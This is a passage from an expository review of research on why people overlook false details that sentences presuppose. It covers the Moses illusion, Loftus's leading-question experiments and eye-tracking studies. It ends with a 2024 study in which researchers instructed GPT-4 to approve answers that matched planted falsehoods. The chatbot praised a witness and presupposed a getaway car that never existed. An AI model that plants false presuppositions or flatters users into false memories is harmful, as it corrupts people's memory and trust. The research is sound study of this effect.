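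Kamas and colleagues found further support by asking another question before each test question. When that question drew attention to a feature that separates the wrong word from the right one, people missed 30% of the errors, compared with 42% after an irrelevant question. This time the improvement didn't come from a general readiness to object. The result suggests that people compare particular features of a word, and that they miss an error when they don't have in mind the features that would expose it.

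The other words in a sentence also affect whether readers notice an error. In a 1990 experiment by Reder and Cleeremans, people who had to watch for wrong words responded correctly 63% of the time when the question contained few terms related to the fact, but only 34% of the time when it contained many. Each additional correct detail apparently makes the whole sentence fit better with what readers remember, which makes the error harder to notice.

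This account can explain the effect of focus if a mismatch counts for more when the word is in focus. Reder and Cleeremans proposed a computer model of memory in which this would happen. As a made-up example, suppose "Moses" differs from "Noah" on two features and "Nixon" differs on seven, and a reader notices an error when the mismatch score reaches four. When the word is out of focus, the reader catches Nixon but misses Moses. If focus doubles the weight of each mismatch, the scores become four and fourteen, and the reader catches both. Focus changes the outcome only for the close error, which is the pattern Sturt and colleagues found for small and large changes in meaning.

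Reder later developed the idea with Park into a two-stage check, which Song and Schwarz call the best-supported explanation. Readers first look quickly for signs of a mismatch, and they check carefully for an error only if they find one. "Nixon" triggers the second check, but "Moses" often doesn't. Song and Schwarz found that people fall for the illusion less often when a question is harder to process, perhaps because the difficulty makes them more wary.

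### Good-enough reading

Partial matching concerns how readers compare a sentence with memory. Theories of "good-enough" processing concern an earlier step, how readers build up the sentence's meaning. According to these theories, readers use quick shortcuts alongside a slower, more detailed analysis, and the shortcuts often finish first. The resulting representation is usually adequate for the reader's purpose, but it can be vague or wrong, and it contains less detail about words that are not in focus.

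The two accounts make the same prediction about Moses and Nixon but explain the failure differently. A reader might register "Moses" fully and compare him too loosely with Noah, or might register little more than "the Old Testament man with the Ark". The change-detection results favour the second explanation, at least for words out of focus, because people missed small changes even though they had no fact to recall. Loose comparison more easily explains the result of the experiment in which an earlier question drew attention to distinguishing features. Both failures could well happen in the same reader.

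The situation a sentence describes can lead readers to overlook what a word means. In 1993 Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of an air crash should be buried. The question presupposes that somebody should bury the survivors, yet only 26% to 46% of people objected, depending on the wording. When the accident involved a bicycle, 73% to 93% did. Both questions used the word "survivors", but people expect deaths and burials after an air crash and not after a bicycle accident. When Barton and Sanford wrote "surviving dead" instead, only 23% noticed the contradiction, presumably because "dead" fitted the situation so well.

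They also varied what people read just before the question. The basic version said only that there was an air crash with many survivors, and 76% of people noticed the problem. When the text added that the survivors were mostly European, which seems relevant to where to bury them, 49% noticed. When the added information instead drew attention to the word "survivors", everybody noticed. Focus can therefore eliminate the illusion in some cases, though the error here was also unusually obvious once people thought about it.

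These accounts all imply that readers are most likely to miss errors that are nearly right. A neighbouring country, a colleague's name or a date a few years out shares most of its features with the correct answer. Even a reader who knows that Curie was Polish could miss the error in "her native Vienna". Expertise should help, because an expert knows more features that distinguish similar things. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite research in which expertise reduced the illusion.

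### Fast and slow answers

The two-stage account seems to imply that people need time and effort to catch a close impostor. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) tested this in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* by having people answer each question twice. For the first answer, participants had five seconds and had to respond while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left little capacity for reflection. They then saw the question again and could take as long as they wanted.

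Each of the 100 participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained an impostor such as Moses. Every question included the option that it couldn't be answered in this form. In a second experiment, 100 other people had only four seconds and a harder pattern to remember. The table gives the results for questions with an impostor.

| | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Share of correct final answers that were already correct at first |
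|---|---|---|---|
| Five seconds, easier pattern | 20.4% | 35.9% | 46.1% |
| Four seconds, harder pattern | 13.3% | 34.4% | 28.1% |

Time to think helped, but in both experiments people still gave the wrong answer twice on more than 60% of the questions with an impostor. They weren't simply guessing, because they did much better on the ordinary questions, with about 90% correct even under time pressure in the first experiment.

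The last column is harder to reconcile with the idea that catching an error always takes effort, because a substantial share of the people who got it right had done so immediately. Some of them may have reflected within the five seconds, and the lower figure under stricter conditions suggests that this may have happened. But even then, more than a quarter of the correct final answers had been correct from the start.

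In the first experiment, people who missed the error rated their confidence in their first answers at 72% on average, compared with 90% for correct first answers to ordinary questions. The gap was similar in the second experiment, at 71% against 87%. Beucler and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that people partly detect the mismatch even when they answer "two". In their revised account, people have both a correct and an incorrect intuition from the beginning, and they usually answer with the stronger one.

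Uncertainty about the facts could explain some of the lower confidence. Beucler and colleagues chose questions that most people in an earlier study could answer, but didn't test each participant's knowledge. People who were unsure who built the Ark would be more likely to miss the error and less confident about their answer. The gap in confidence is still consistent with eye-movement studies in which readers react to errors in the background.

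In a third experiment, with 200 participants, Beucler and colleagues compared close impostors such as Moses with more distant ones such as Goliath. People's quick answers and their doubts about wrong answers both tended to depend on how close the impostor was. This fits partial matching, since Goliath also comes from the Old Testament but has less in common with Noah than Moses does.

The wrong word was always in the background of the question. For example, participants were asked who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball. The experiments therefore can't show whether moving an error into focus strengthens the immediate sense that something is wrong or makes people more likely to stop and check.

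## Presupposed falsehoods and later memory

An unnoticed false detail does little harm unless the reader remembers it later. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus tested whether such details last in memory by including them in questions to eyewitnesses. Her experiments suggest that people sometimes remember seeing things that a question had only presupposed.

### The broken headlight and the school bus

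Loftus and Zanni showed 100 students a short film of a car accident and gave them 22 questions about it. Six of the questions were about particular objects, three of which were in the film. Half the students read "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half "Did you see the broken headlight?" The version with "the" presupposes that there was a broken headlight, so the only question is whether the student noticed it. Students who read "the" were more likely to say they had seen an object, whether or not it was in the film.

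Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, tested whether a presupposition in one question changes the answer to a later question. In the first experiment, 150 students watched a driver run a stop sign and cause a pile-up. Loftus then asked some of them how fast the car was going "when it ran the stop sign", and others how fast it was going "when it turned right". A few minutes later, 53% of the first group and 35% of the second said they had seen a stop sign.

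That stop sign was in the film, so the question may only have refreshed a genuine memory. In the next experiments, the presuppositions were false. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then answered a question about either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, students asked about four remembered 6.4 demonstrators on average, and those asked about twelve remembered 8.9. Only 10% of each group gave the exact number from their question, so few were just repeating it.

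Another 150 students watched a car accident and estimated the speed of a white sports car. For half of them, the question mentioned that the car had "passed the barn", although there was no barn. A week later, 13 of these students (17.3%) said they had seen a barn, compared with 2 of the others (2.7%).

Perhaps those 13 students only remembered that somebody had mentioned a barn. To check this, Loftus ran a final experiment with three groups of 50 students. After a three-minute film, one group answered questions that presupposed five things not in the film. A second group answered direct questions about whether they had seen the same five things. The third group answered only the 40 filler questions that everyone received. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions. The table shows how many students said "yes", which was always the wrong answer.

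| Question with a false presupposition | Not asked before | Asked directly before | Presupposed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you see the children getting on the school bus? | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| At the beginning of the film, was the truck parked beside the car? | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Did another car cross the center line on the country road? | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Did the woman who was pushing the carriage cross into the road? | 26% | 36% | 54% |
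| Did you see a station wagon parked in front of the barn? | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

Asking directly about a thing may have had a small effect, but the difference from the group that had not been asked was not statistically significant. The difference between presupposing a thing and asking about it was significant. In all three groups, more people falsely remembered the woman with the carriage than any other item, probably because the film showed a man pushing one, so the false detail was close to the truth, as with Moses and Noah.

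Loftus suggests that people take a presupposition to refer to something already in their memory. When they find nothing there, they may add the new detail to their memory of the event and later be unable to tell it from what they saw. If so, the accommodation outlasted the conversation, since some of the students still reported the barn a week later.

### What the question pairs leave open

Giunta and colleagues point out that the two kinds of question in the last experiment differ in topic. "Did you see a school bus in the film?" is about the bus, so it makes people think about whether there was one. "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" is about the children, so people might overlook the bus because they are thinking about the children, whether or not the sentence presupposes that there was one.

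The final test was also easier for students who had answered the direct questions, because they saw the same questions again a week later and could repeat their earlier "no". Students who had answered the presupposing questions had never had to say whether there was a bus.

Another problem is that a direct question, such as "Did you see a school bus?", doesn't assert that there was one. The experiment therefore shows that presupposing a falsehood does more damage than asking about it. For readers of ordinary prose, it is more useful to compare a falsehood that a text presupposes with the same falsehood stated outright.

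A later experiment has much the same limits. In *Do you really know what you have seen?* (1996), Fiedler and colleagues showed people a film of a flat and asked about objects that were not in it. One question presupposed a shopping basket by asking what "the shopping basket near the wardrobe" was made of, and another asked whether there was a basket in the corridor. People later wrongly recognised more of the presupposed objects than of those whose existence had been asked about. But the two questions also ask about different things, the basket's material and its existence, and neither states that there was a basket.

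### A cat, some combs and three ways to mention them

Giunta and colleagues replaced the questions with statements to compare presupposition with assertion. They showed Italian students a cartoon of about two and a half minutes in which a cat causes trouble in a bathroom while its owner showers. The students then listened to 20 recorded sentences about the cartoon and answered "true", "false" or "I don't know" to each. The analysis covers 86 of the students.

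Six of the sentences contained a false detail that the experimenters had written in three versions. Three of the details used definite descriptions such as "the combs", and three used clauses of time. Here is one of each, in English translation, with capitals for the main stress:

| Version | Definite description | Clause of time |
|---|---|---|
| Unfocused presupposition | The CAT did not like the combs. | When the cat scratches its nose, the master is singing in the SHOWER. |
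| Focused presupposition | The cat did not like the COMBS. | The master is singing in the shower when the cat scratches its NOSE. |
| Assertion | There were COMBS, and the cat didn't like THEM. | The cat scratches its NOSE, and the master is singing in the SHOWER. |

The cartoon has no combs, and the cat never scratches its nose. The cat does chew some toothbrushes and dislike them, so the combs are another error that is close to the truth. Each student heard all six false details, but only one version of each.

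In this design, a false detail can be in focus and still be presupposed, unlike in the cleft experiments with Moses. If focus turns a presupposition into a second main point, as some linguists think, people should notice the false detail about the combs more often when the speaker stresses it.

Students scored 1 point for answering "false", 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for "true". For definite descriptions, they scored 0.33 lower when the false detail was an unfocused presupposition than when it was an assertion, and 0.31 lower when it was a focused presupposition. Both differences were statistically significant. A drop of 0.33 could mean that one student in six switched from "false" to "true", or that one in three switched from "false" to "I don't know".

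A student who noticed that there were no combs might have thought the sentence neither true nor false, as Strawson would, and chosen "I don't know" as the closest answer. That student would have lost a point despite catching the error. Giunta and colleagues included "I don't know" so that people would choose "true" or "false" only when they were sure, and they regard the effect as more robust because it appeared anyway. A fourth option, such as "there were no combs", would have shown how many students caught the error but didn't want to call the sentence false.

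Focus made no visible difference. Scores for focused and unfocused presuppositions were only 0.02 apart, although the uncertainty allows for a benefit of about 0.2. Time clauses showed a broadly similar pattern, with estimated drops of 0.19 for unfocused and 0.26 for focused presuppositions. So stressing a presupposed detail may not make people much more likely to question it, although moving a wrong name into focus with a cleft made people much more likely to notice it in the Moses experiments.

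### The same details a week later

A week later, the students judged all six false details again without seeing the cartoon. This time everyone heard them as assertions, such as "There were COMBS". The next table shows how much lower students scored on details they had first heard as presuppositions rather than assertions.

| How the student first heard the detail | Drop right after the cartoon | Drop a week later | p-value a week later |
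|---|---|---|---|
| Definite description, unfocused | 0.33 | 0.18 | .093 |
| Definite description, focused | 0.31 | 0.02 | .83 |
| Clause of time, unfocused | 0.19 | 0.24 | .022 |
| Clause of time, focused | 0.26 | 0.22 | .037 |

For clauses of time, the disadvantage of presupposition persisted after a week and was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. For definite descriptions, which Loftus had used, only unfocused presuppositions showed a sizeable drop, and it was not significant at the conventional .05 level (p = .093).

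Giunta and colleagues correctly call this last result a trend when they first report it. But in their summary they describe a "significant" effect that appears only if the presupposition was unfocused, and they write in the abstract that focus shapes later memory for definite descriptions. The statistics don't support either statement. A direct comparison of focused and unfocused descriptions gave p = .30, and the test of whether focus worked differently for the two triggers was not significant either.

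This weakens the theory they build on the result. They propose that accommodation consists of two processes, accepting a claim for the sake of the conversation and adding it to one's beliefs. Focus would then block only the second, and only for simple content such as the existence of combs. The proposal is reasonable, and close to Stalnaker's distinction between acceptance and belief, but the experiment is not good evidence for it. The authors themselves describe the interpretation as speculative.

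The experiment also had very few items. Each student gave one answer for each combination of trigger and version, and the comparison between triggers depends on three false details of each kind. If one of the three time clauses described something unusually easy to imagine, it could have changed the result for the whole group. It is also harder to judge whether a cat scratched its nose at some point than whether there were combs, and right after the cartoon the students tended to score lower on asserted events than on asserted objects.

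The test a week later still gave one group an advantage, as Loftus's had. Students in the assertion group had already judged a statement almost identical to "There were COMBS", so some of them may have remembered their earlier answer, while the other students had heard about the combs only in passing.

Students often accepted asserted falsehoods too. For definite descriptions, the average score a week later was −0.31 after an unfocused presupposition, −0.16 after a focused one and about −0.14 after an assertion. A negative score means that more students accepted the false detail than rejected it. But every student had heard about the combs in some form, so the experiment can't show how many would have misremembered the toothbrushes as combs without hearing about them. Loftus's experiment included a group that had never heard of the school bus, and a new version of the Italian experiment would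 need such a group too.

A French-language version of Loftus's method produced a similarly uncertain result. Smith and Raymond-Tremblay (2017), in *L’influence des présuppositions sur les témoignages sollicités par questions*, showed people security footage of a bungled robbery at a petrol station. Some questions afterwards presupposed a correct detail, such as "the yellow bin", and others a false one, such as "the green bin". A week later, participants chose between the two. The false presuppositions increased errors, but not significantly (p = .09), while the true ones clearly reduced them (p < .01). The experiment had only 57 participants in three groups, with four critical questions each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The benefit of true presuppositions agrees with Loftus's result for the real stop sign. People seem to learn from background information whether or not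 it is correct, which helps them when the source is reliable.

### Recalling what a tweet took for granted

A background claim can mislead readers only if they take it in. In *Recalling presupposed information* (2023), Masia, Garassino and colleagues tested how well people take in such claims, using tweets by four Italian politicians, including Giorgia Meloni and Matteo Salvini. They removed the writer's name from each tweet and lightly edited the text. The 117 participants read one tweet at a time and then, on the next page, rated how sure they were that it had contained a particular piece of information. Every tweet except the fillers had contained the information in question.

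Half of the critical tweets used definite descriptions, such as "the approval of the superbonus by the government". The assertive version was "The government approved the superbonus". The other half used the verb "continue", as in a complaint that the government "keeps postponing" a culture voucher, which presupposes that it had postponed the voucher before. In the assertive version, the government "has postponed and is postponing" it. The table gives the estimated chance that a reader would be certain the information had been in the tweet.

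| Trigger | Presupposed | Asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description | 54% | 86% |
| "Continue" | 61% | 53% |

With definite descriptions, readers were much less certain about presupposed information, but with "continue" they were slightly more certain about it. Masia and colleagues suggest that this difference may have to do with where the information was in the sentence. The definite descriptions were all subjects that came before the verb, where the topic usually goes, while "continue" was a verb, and verbs are usually closer to the main point. This explanation would fit the experiments on focus, but position and trigger changed together, so the results can't show which mattered.

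The wording of the questions is another possible cause. For "continue", the question was whether the government had delayed the voucher "in the past", a phrase that did not appear in the tweets. Masia and colleagues acknowledge that readers who looked for an exact match may have hesitated. The asserted version, "has postponed and is postponing", is also awkward, which may have lowered its score. The small reversal for "continue" is therefore much less convincing than the large gap for definite descriptions.

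Even that gap partly reflects how readers interpreted the tweet, not just how well they remembered it. A reader who perfectly remembered "the approval of the superbonus by the government" might still have answered "probably yes", because the tweet only implied that the government had approved it. Baker and Wagner's simpler recognition test showed no such gap between asides and main clauses.

The tweet study also didn't test false information, and poorer recall of a claim could make it either less harmful or more so. A reader who hardly registered the approval of the superbonus may never think of it again, but one who absorbed it without noticing its source would have trouble tracing it to a politician's tweet. Masia and colleagues call it a key problem for the field that people seem to process presuppositions superficially and yet these appear to have lasting effects on what they believe.

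### Who is asking

The participants in Loftus's experiments had no reason to distrust the questions, which came from a researcher who had presumably seen the film and had nothing to gain from inventing a barn. In *Leading Questions and Memory: Pragmatic Constraints*, Dodd and Bradshaw (1980) tested what happens when the source has a motive to mislead.

They showed 106 students slides of a collision between two cars and then gave them a questionnaire. For one group, four of the questions contained false presuppositions. One asked whether "the bushes on the southeast corner" could have blocked a driver's view, although there were no bushes. A second group answered the same questions but were told in the instructions that they had been prepared by the lawyer for the driver who caused the accident. A control group answered neutral versions, such as whether "anything" on the corner could have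 blocked the view. Two days later, everyone answered direct questions about the four presupposed things.

In a second experiment, 111 high-school students saw the same slides and then read an eyewitness account of the accident. The account contained three false presuppositions and came from either a bystander or the driver at fault. The control group read a bystander's account without the false details. These students answered the direct questions immediately after reading.

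| Experiment | False details reported, control group | Neutral or unnamed source | Source with a motive to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 11% | 24% | 14% |
| Eyewitness account | 19% | 37% | 26% |

In both experiments, false presuppositions roughly doubled the number of false reports when people had no reason to be suspicious. When the presuppositions came from the lawyer or the guilty driver, the number was much lower and not significantly different from the control group's. Dodd and Bradshaw conclude that people don't accept presuppositions automatically, but consider who is speaking and why.

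The distrust may not have protected people completely. In the second experiment, students who read the guilty driver's account still gave 26% false reports, compared with 19% in the control group. With fewer than 40 students in each group, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The lawyer version told students to "consider the source", so we can't tell from it whether they would have done so unprompted. The second experiment is better evidence because it had no such instruction. It is also closer to ordinary reading, because the false details were in a written account.

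The students seem to have distrusted the particular details that came from the suspect source. Suspicion doesn't appear to have made them answer "no" more often in general, because all groups answered the filler questions about the same way.

The neutral source may have changed what the students reported without changing what they remembered. McCloskey and Zaragoza argued in 1985 that people in such experiments may remember the event correctly but assume that the researcher knows better. A student who didn't recall any bushes might report them anyway because the questionnaire had mentioned them. On this view, the lawyer's questions failed because the students saw no reason to defer to a lawyer, and their memory of the corner was never affected. Smith and Raymond-Tremblay note that the distinction matters little in court, where a false report misleads the investigator whatever its cause.

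A recent replication suggests that deference explains some of the effect but not all of it. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, showed people a car accident made in a video game and later gave some of them a misleading witness statement about a traffic sign. These people were less likely than a control group to report the correct sign. In a second experiment, participants chose from four signs and could bet points on their answers, which gave them a reason to rely on their own memory. The effect shrank but didn't disappear. The experiments didn't compare presupposed with asserted misinformation, so they can't show whether deference matters more when a false detail is presupposed. When a chatbot supplies the false details, as in newer versions of the memory experiment, the outcome may depend on whether people see the chatbot as more like the bystander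 or the lawyer.

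## Studies in which readers did react to background errors

Most of the experiments so far relied on what people were able and willing to report about an error. Psychologists can also time how long people take to read a sentence, or record their eye movements and brain activity, and these measures often show a reaction to background errors. In one older experiment, people even reported more errors when a sentence treated the false information as already known.

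### The truck that had been a bus

In *Validating presupposed versus focused text information*, Singer, Solar and Spear (2017) gave people stories that mentioned a particular thing early on, such as a truck or a bus. Later, a character said or thought something about the truck, which fitted the story only for people who had read about a truck.

The experimenters also varied whether the later sentence presented the truck as given, meaning already familiar to the reader, or as new. In a made-up example, "He said that the truck had a flat tyre" treats the truck as given, while "He said that the vehicle with the flat tyre was a truck" presents it as new. Readers slowed down at a mismatch by similar amounts in both cases, and this held for several grammatical constructions and for different distances between the two mentions. If readers checked background information less, they should have slowed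 down less when the truck was given.

People read a word faster when they have just seen it, so readers of the matching story, who had already met the word "truck", might have had an advantage without checking anything. The fourth experiment helps to address this problem. It used only given information and varied the main verb, which was either factive, like "know", or non-factive, like "think". If a character knows something about the truck, the narrator is also presenting it as true. A character who only thinks it may be mistaken, so the story doesn't contradict itself.

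The effect of the mismatch depended on the verb, much as it did in an earlier experiment by Singer (2006). In *Text Verification and Verb Factivity*, Ferretti, Singer and Patterson (2007) quote a passage of the kind Singer used, in which a man called Dan drives past a truck or a bus that has stopped with a flat tyre. Later a policeman talks to Dan in a diner and either "comprehended" or "implied" that the vehicle was a truck. When it had been a bus, readers slowed down after verbs like "comprehended" but not after verbs like "implied". Readers of the matching story had already read the word "truck" whichever verb followed, so repetition alone can't explain why the verb made a difference.

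By the linguists' definition, "comprehended that the vehicle with the flat was a truck" presupposes that the vehicle was a truck, even though "truck" is the newest information in the sentence. So readers in 2006 were already reacting to a false presupposition, but the wrong word was in focus. In the 2017 experiments, readers reacted about as strongly when the wrong word was old information.

Ferretti and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of 48 people as they read such passages one word at a time. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the critical word appeared, the response depended on whether the word matched the earlier text, regardless of the verb. Between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds, a mismatch changed the response only after factive verbs. People apparently noticed the mismatch after "implied" as well, but had no trouble fitting it into the story.

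*Discourse updating* (Richter and Singer, 2017) describes a similar experiment from 2013 that comes close to showing accommodation as it happens. Participants read stories about a cyclist named Ken, who ate oranges, apples or something unspecified on the way to practice. Everyone later read "The coach knew that it was oranges that Ken had eaten." If Ken had eaten apples, brain activity about 750 milliseconds after "oranges" indicated that readers had detected the contradiction. If the story hadn't said what he ate, that response was weaker, but a slightly later one, which researchers associate with adding information to one's picture of a story, was stronger. Both responses are roughly what the common-ground model predicts.

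### Why "this stability" gives an error away

The slowdowns don't show whether readers could have said what was wrong. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, asked 94 students to search short texts for contradictions and explain any they found. One text reported that Americans' political opinions were changing erratically. Its last sentence then contradicted this in one of two ways:

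- **As given information:** feelings of confusion may explain "this stability in the opinions of the electorate".
- **As new information:** feelings of confusion may discourage people from taking part in politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions".

The contradictory sentences were always next to each other at the end of the text. Half the students read them in a single paragraph, and the other half read two introductory paragraphs first. The table shows how many caught the contradiction.

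| Length of text | Contradiction in given information | Contradiction in new information |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 89% | 68% |
| Three paragraphs | 64% | 38% |

This is the opposite of what Baker and Wagner found for main and subordinate clauses. According to Glenberg and colleagues, "this stability" refers to something the text has supposedly already described, so readers look for it in what came before, find the erratic changes, and notice the conflict. In their account, new information has nothing earlier to match, so readers just attach it to what the sentence has said so far. *Discourse comprehension and referential processing* likewise describes how a word such as "the" prompts readers to search the context for whatever the phrase refers to.

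Loftus's witnesses may have searched their memory of the film in the same way, but they probably remembered nothing that ruled out a barn. Glenberg's readers could reread the contradictory statement, which was in the previous sentence.

The two versions also differ in how clearly they contradict the text. The experimenters made the given version by changing only a word or two of a consistent sentence, but rewrote the whole sentence for the new version. In a text about currency devaluation, foreign demand for American goods has just increased. The given version then mentions "this limited foreign demand", which makes no sense. In the new version, manufacturers cut their inventories, which lengthens delivery times and limits foreign demand. A reader could reasonably conclude that demand rose and later fell. Some readers who seemed to miss a contradiction may have interpreted the text sensibly,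 and with only three topics the experiment can't rule this out.

Many students were also unaware that they had missed anything. In 45 of the 66 cases where they failed to find the contradiction, they rated their understanding of the text at 3 or 4 on a four-point scale.

### Eye movements after an unreported error

Eye movements can show whether people react to an error that they don't report. In *Validation of semantic illusions independent of anomaly detection*, Cook, Walsh and colleagues (2016) recorded people's eye movements as they read true-or-false statements. Some statements contained a wrong word that was either closely related to the right one, as Moses is to Noah, or less closely related.

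People had immediate difficulty only when they caught the error and the wrong word was less closely related to the correct one. Slightly later, they had difficulty with every kind of error, whether or not they caught it. So people who accept a statement about Moses and the Ark may still hesitate shortly after reading the name.

Another eye-tracking study, *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness*, found no such hesitation. Participants read passages containing hard-to-detect errors, and both early and late measures showed disrupted eye movements only when participants also reported the error. The study concluded that people miss these errors because they process word meanings only shallowly, as theories of good-enough reading also propose.

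*Shallow semantic processing of text* (Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman, 2007) used sentences such as one about Amanda, who "was bouncing all over" after taking too many sedatives. Readers often failed to report such anomalies, but their eye fixations gave evidence that they detected them while reading.

The disagreement is hard to settle. Many other things affect eye movements and can hide a brief hesitation, so one study's failure to find it doesn't prove that there was none. Readers may also notice an error without reporting it. Some of Cook's participants may have had a conscious doubt and still decided that the statement was probably true. The task could matter too, since judging whether statements are true encourages people to check them.

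The hesitation is easy to miss, perhaps because it can come after the sentence with the error. Richter and Singer describe an experiment by Cook and O'Brien in which a vegetarian character ordered either a cheeseburger or a tuna salad sandwich. Readers slowed down more at that sentence if she ordered the cheeseburger. One sentence later, they were slower if she had ordered the tuna, a less obvious inconsistency. An experimenter who timed only the sentence with the error would have underestimated the reaction to the tuna. Similarly, a reader of "her native Vienna" could hesitate only after the text has moved on to Paris.

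### Do readers check everything?

Validation is psychologists' term for checking new text against memory or earlier text. According to the theory of routine validation, people do this without deciding to, as a normal part of understanding a sentence. In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) defended a version of the theory against the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people at first accept whatever they understand and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. But Gilbert's participants had learned invented facts, for example about an imaginary animal called a "glark", so they had no knowledge to check those facts against.

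Richter and colleagues used real facts instead. In their first experiment, 36 students studied statements labelled "true" or "false", sometimes while also reacting to a tone. The distraction lowered their later accuracy on false statements from 55% to 45% when they had only weak beliefs about the subject. When they had strong beliefs, as with the claim that soft soap is edible, accuracy fell only from 83% to 79%. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so knowledge may not have protected them completely.

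Richter and colleagues' third experiment tested whether people check facts even when their task doesn't require it. Thirty-two students saw three-word statements one word at a time and had to say whether the last word was spelled correctly. When it was, they took an average of 744 milliseconds to confirm the spelling if the statement was true and 893 if it was false. The false statements seem to have prompted a "no" that slowed the "yes" they needed for the spelling. The researchers checked that the words in the true and false statements were about equally closely associated, so the delay probably didn't come from unusual word combinations.

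These are strong results for obvious falsehoods, but every false claim was the main point of its sentence, and a pretest had confirmed that people were sure of the facts. Richter and colleagues also limit the theory to cases where the relevant knowledge comes to mind easily, the reader is confident in it, and it bears on whether the claim is true. Someone who knows that Noah built the Ark may not think of that when reading about Moses, and could then miss the error despite routine checking.

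Under both the shallow-processing and validation accounts, people should miss the error in the Moses question, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. If processing is shallow, an unreported error should leave no trace, whereas on the validation account readers do check, and an error can make them hesitate without their becoming aware of it. The conflicting eye-movement studies bear directly on this difference.

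The limits also make routine validation hard to refute. If a reader shows no reaction to an error, a defender of the theory can always say that the relevant knowledge didn't come to mind. A fair test must measure how easily that knowledge comes to mind before the reader sees the sentence. Singer and colleagues themselves think that both types of theory can fit the evidence, because the text and the reader affect how well validation works.

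### Hesitating, reporting and looking back

Slowing down at an error and reporting it may be separate steps. A reader might hesitate equally at a false main point and a false aside, but work out what is wrong more often with the main point. This would reconcile Singer's similar slowdowns with Baker and Wagner's different detection rates. Cook's eye-movement results support the idea, as does the lower confidence that Beucler and colleagues found in people who missed a wrong name.

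The missing evidence is an experiment that moves the same error between the background and the main point and measures both reading times and how often readers report the error. This explanation also can't account for Glenberg's result, because those students reported errors in given information more often than errors in new information.

Another possible explanation is that contradictions within a text differ from conflicts with general knowledge. The stories about trucks and the texts about politics contained the correct information, so readers needed only to remember it or look back. The Moses question requires them to recall from general knowledge who built the Ark. This explanation fits Glenberg's result well, because a phrase like "this stability" can lead a reader to a conflicting statement only if the text contains one.

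This difference can't explain everything, because readers also react to conflicts with what they know about the world. Cook's statements conflicted with general knowledge and still caused delayed difficulty. *Validation* (2018) compared the two kinds of conflict directly, using informational texts that people read at their own pace. It found that checking against the text and checking against knowledge follow different time courses, and that working memory affects only checking against knowledge. The distinction is therefore real, but it explains differences in reporting better than reading times.

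The two explanations make different predictions about AI answers. Suppose an answer says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and later refers to "her native Vienna". If hesitating and reporting are separate steps, readers will slow down at "Vienna" but often fail to say why. If noticing the error depends on whether the text contains the correct information, the presupposition may even help them notice it, because "native" reminds readers of the earlier statement about her birthplace.

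That help probably depends on how the answer is written. Glenberg's students caught fewer contradictions in longer texts, even though the two conflicting sentences were still side by side. The later passage may also need to remind readers of the earlier one. Richter and Singer describe a story about Susan, who had to book a flight before midnight but went to bed without doing so. Readers slowed down at this only if she was in the same place where she had thought about the flight, such as a particular sofa.

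Now suppose the answer mentions "her native Vienna" but never Warsaw. On the first explanation, a reader who knows where Curie was born will still hesitate, perhaps a sentence later, and may well not object. On the second, the word "native" no longer helps the reader notice the error, because a reader who looks back finds no other birthplace in the answer. Neither explanation predicts a reaction from a reader who doesn't know where Curie was born, and people who ask a chatbot about her often won't know.

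Even a reader who hesitates may go on to accept the error. Richter and Singer report an experiment in which people read stories containing false claims, such as that Newton invented the theory of relativity. Afterwards, the readers gave the false answer to a fifth of the questions they had answered correctly two weeks before, and to a tenth of those they had originally answered with high confidence.

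The source can also influence whether people accept a doubtful claim. Foy, LoCasto and colleagues (2017), in *Would a Madman Have Been so Wise as This?*, had people read a story whose narrator they rated as insane. The experimenters varied how plausible an event in the story was and whether more credible characters confirmed or contradicted the narrator's account of it. Readers were more likely to believe the narrator when the event was plausible and the other characters confirmed it. A wrong birthplace such as Vienna is plausible, so a reader who slightly doubts it might stop doubting it after seeing the same error on a trusted website. The study doesn't show that a credible source can make people accept an implausible claim.

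## Chatbots that feed people false details

Almost fifty years after her experiment with the barn and the school bus, Loftus worked on a new version in which a chatbot asked the questions. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed shop robbery. Some of them then answered misleading questions about it, on a form or in a chat.

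### Five planted details

After the video, participants played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes. The researchers then assigned them at random to four groups of 50:

- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on an online form.
- The third group answered the same questions in a chat with what they were told was an AI police chatbot. It followed a script and didn't comment on their answers.
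- The fourth group had the same chat, except that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, commented on their answers.

Five of the 25 questions were misleading, and each one presupposed its false detail.

| What the question asked | What it falsely presupposed | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a security camera in front of the store? | The robbers came by car. | "the store where the robbers dropped off the car" |
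| Did the male customer resist? | A robber brandished a knife. | clause with "when" |
| Did the robber try to steal anything else? | He put the cash into a backpack. | "after" |
| Did the cashier hand over the money after a threat with a gun? | A robber wore a brown hoodie. | "the robber in a brown hoodie" |
| Did the customer at the counter get down on the ground? | A robber had a tattoo. | "the robber with the tattoo" |

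The robbers had in fact arrived on foot. Answering the first question with either "yes" or "no" leaves the mention of a car unchallenged. Chan and colleagues describe a "yes" as confirming the false detail, although strictly speaking it confirms only that there was a camera.

The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to approve of answers that matched either the truth or the planted version. When one participant said "yes" to the camera question, the chatbot called the answer correct, said that the camera had probably filmed "the robbers' vehicle" and praised the person's attention to detail. The chatbot again presupposed that there was a car, rather than asserting it, while confirming something else.

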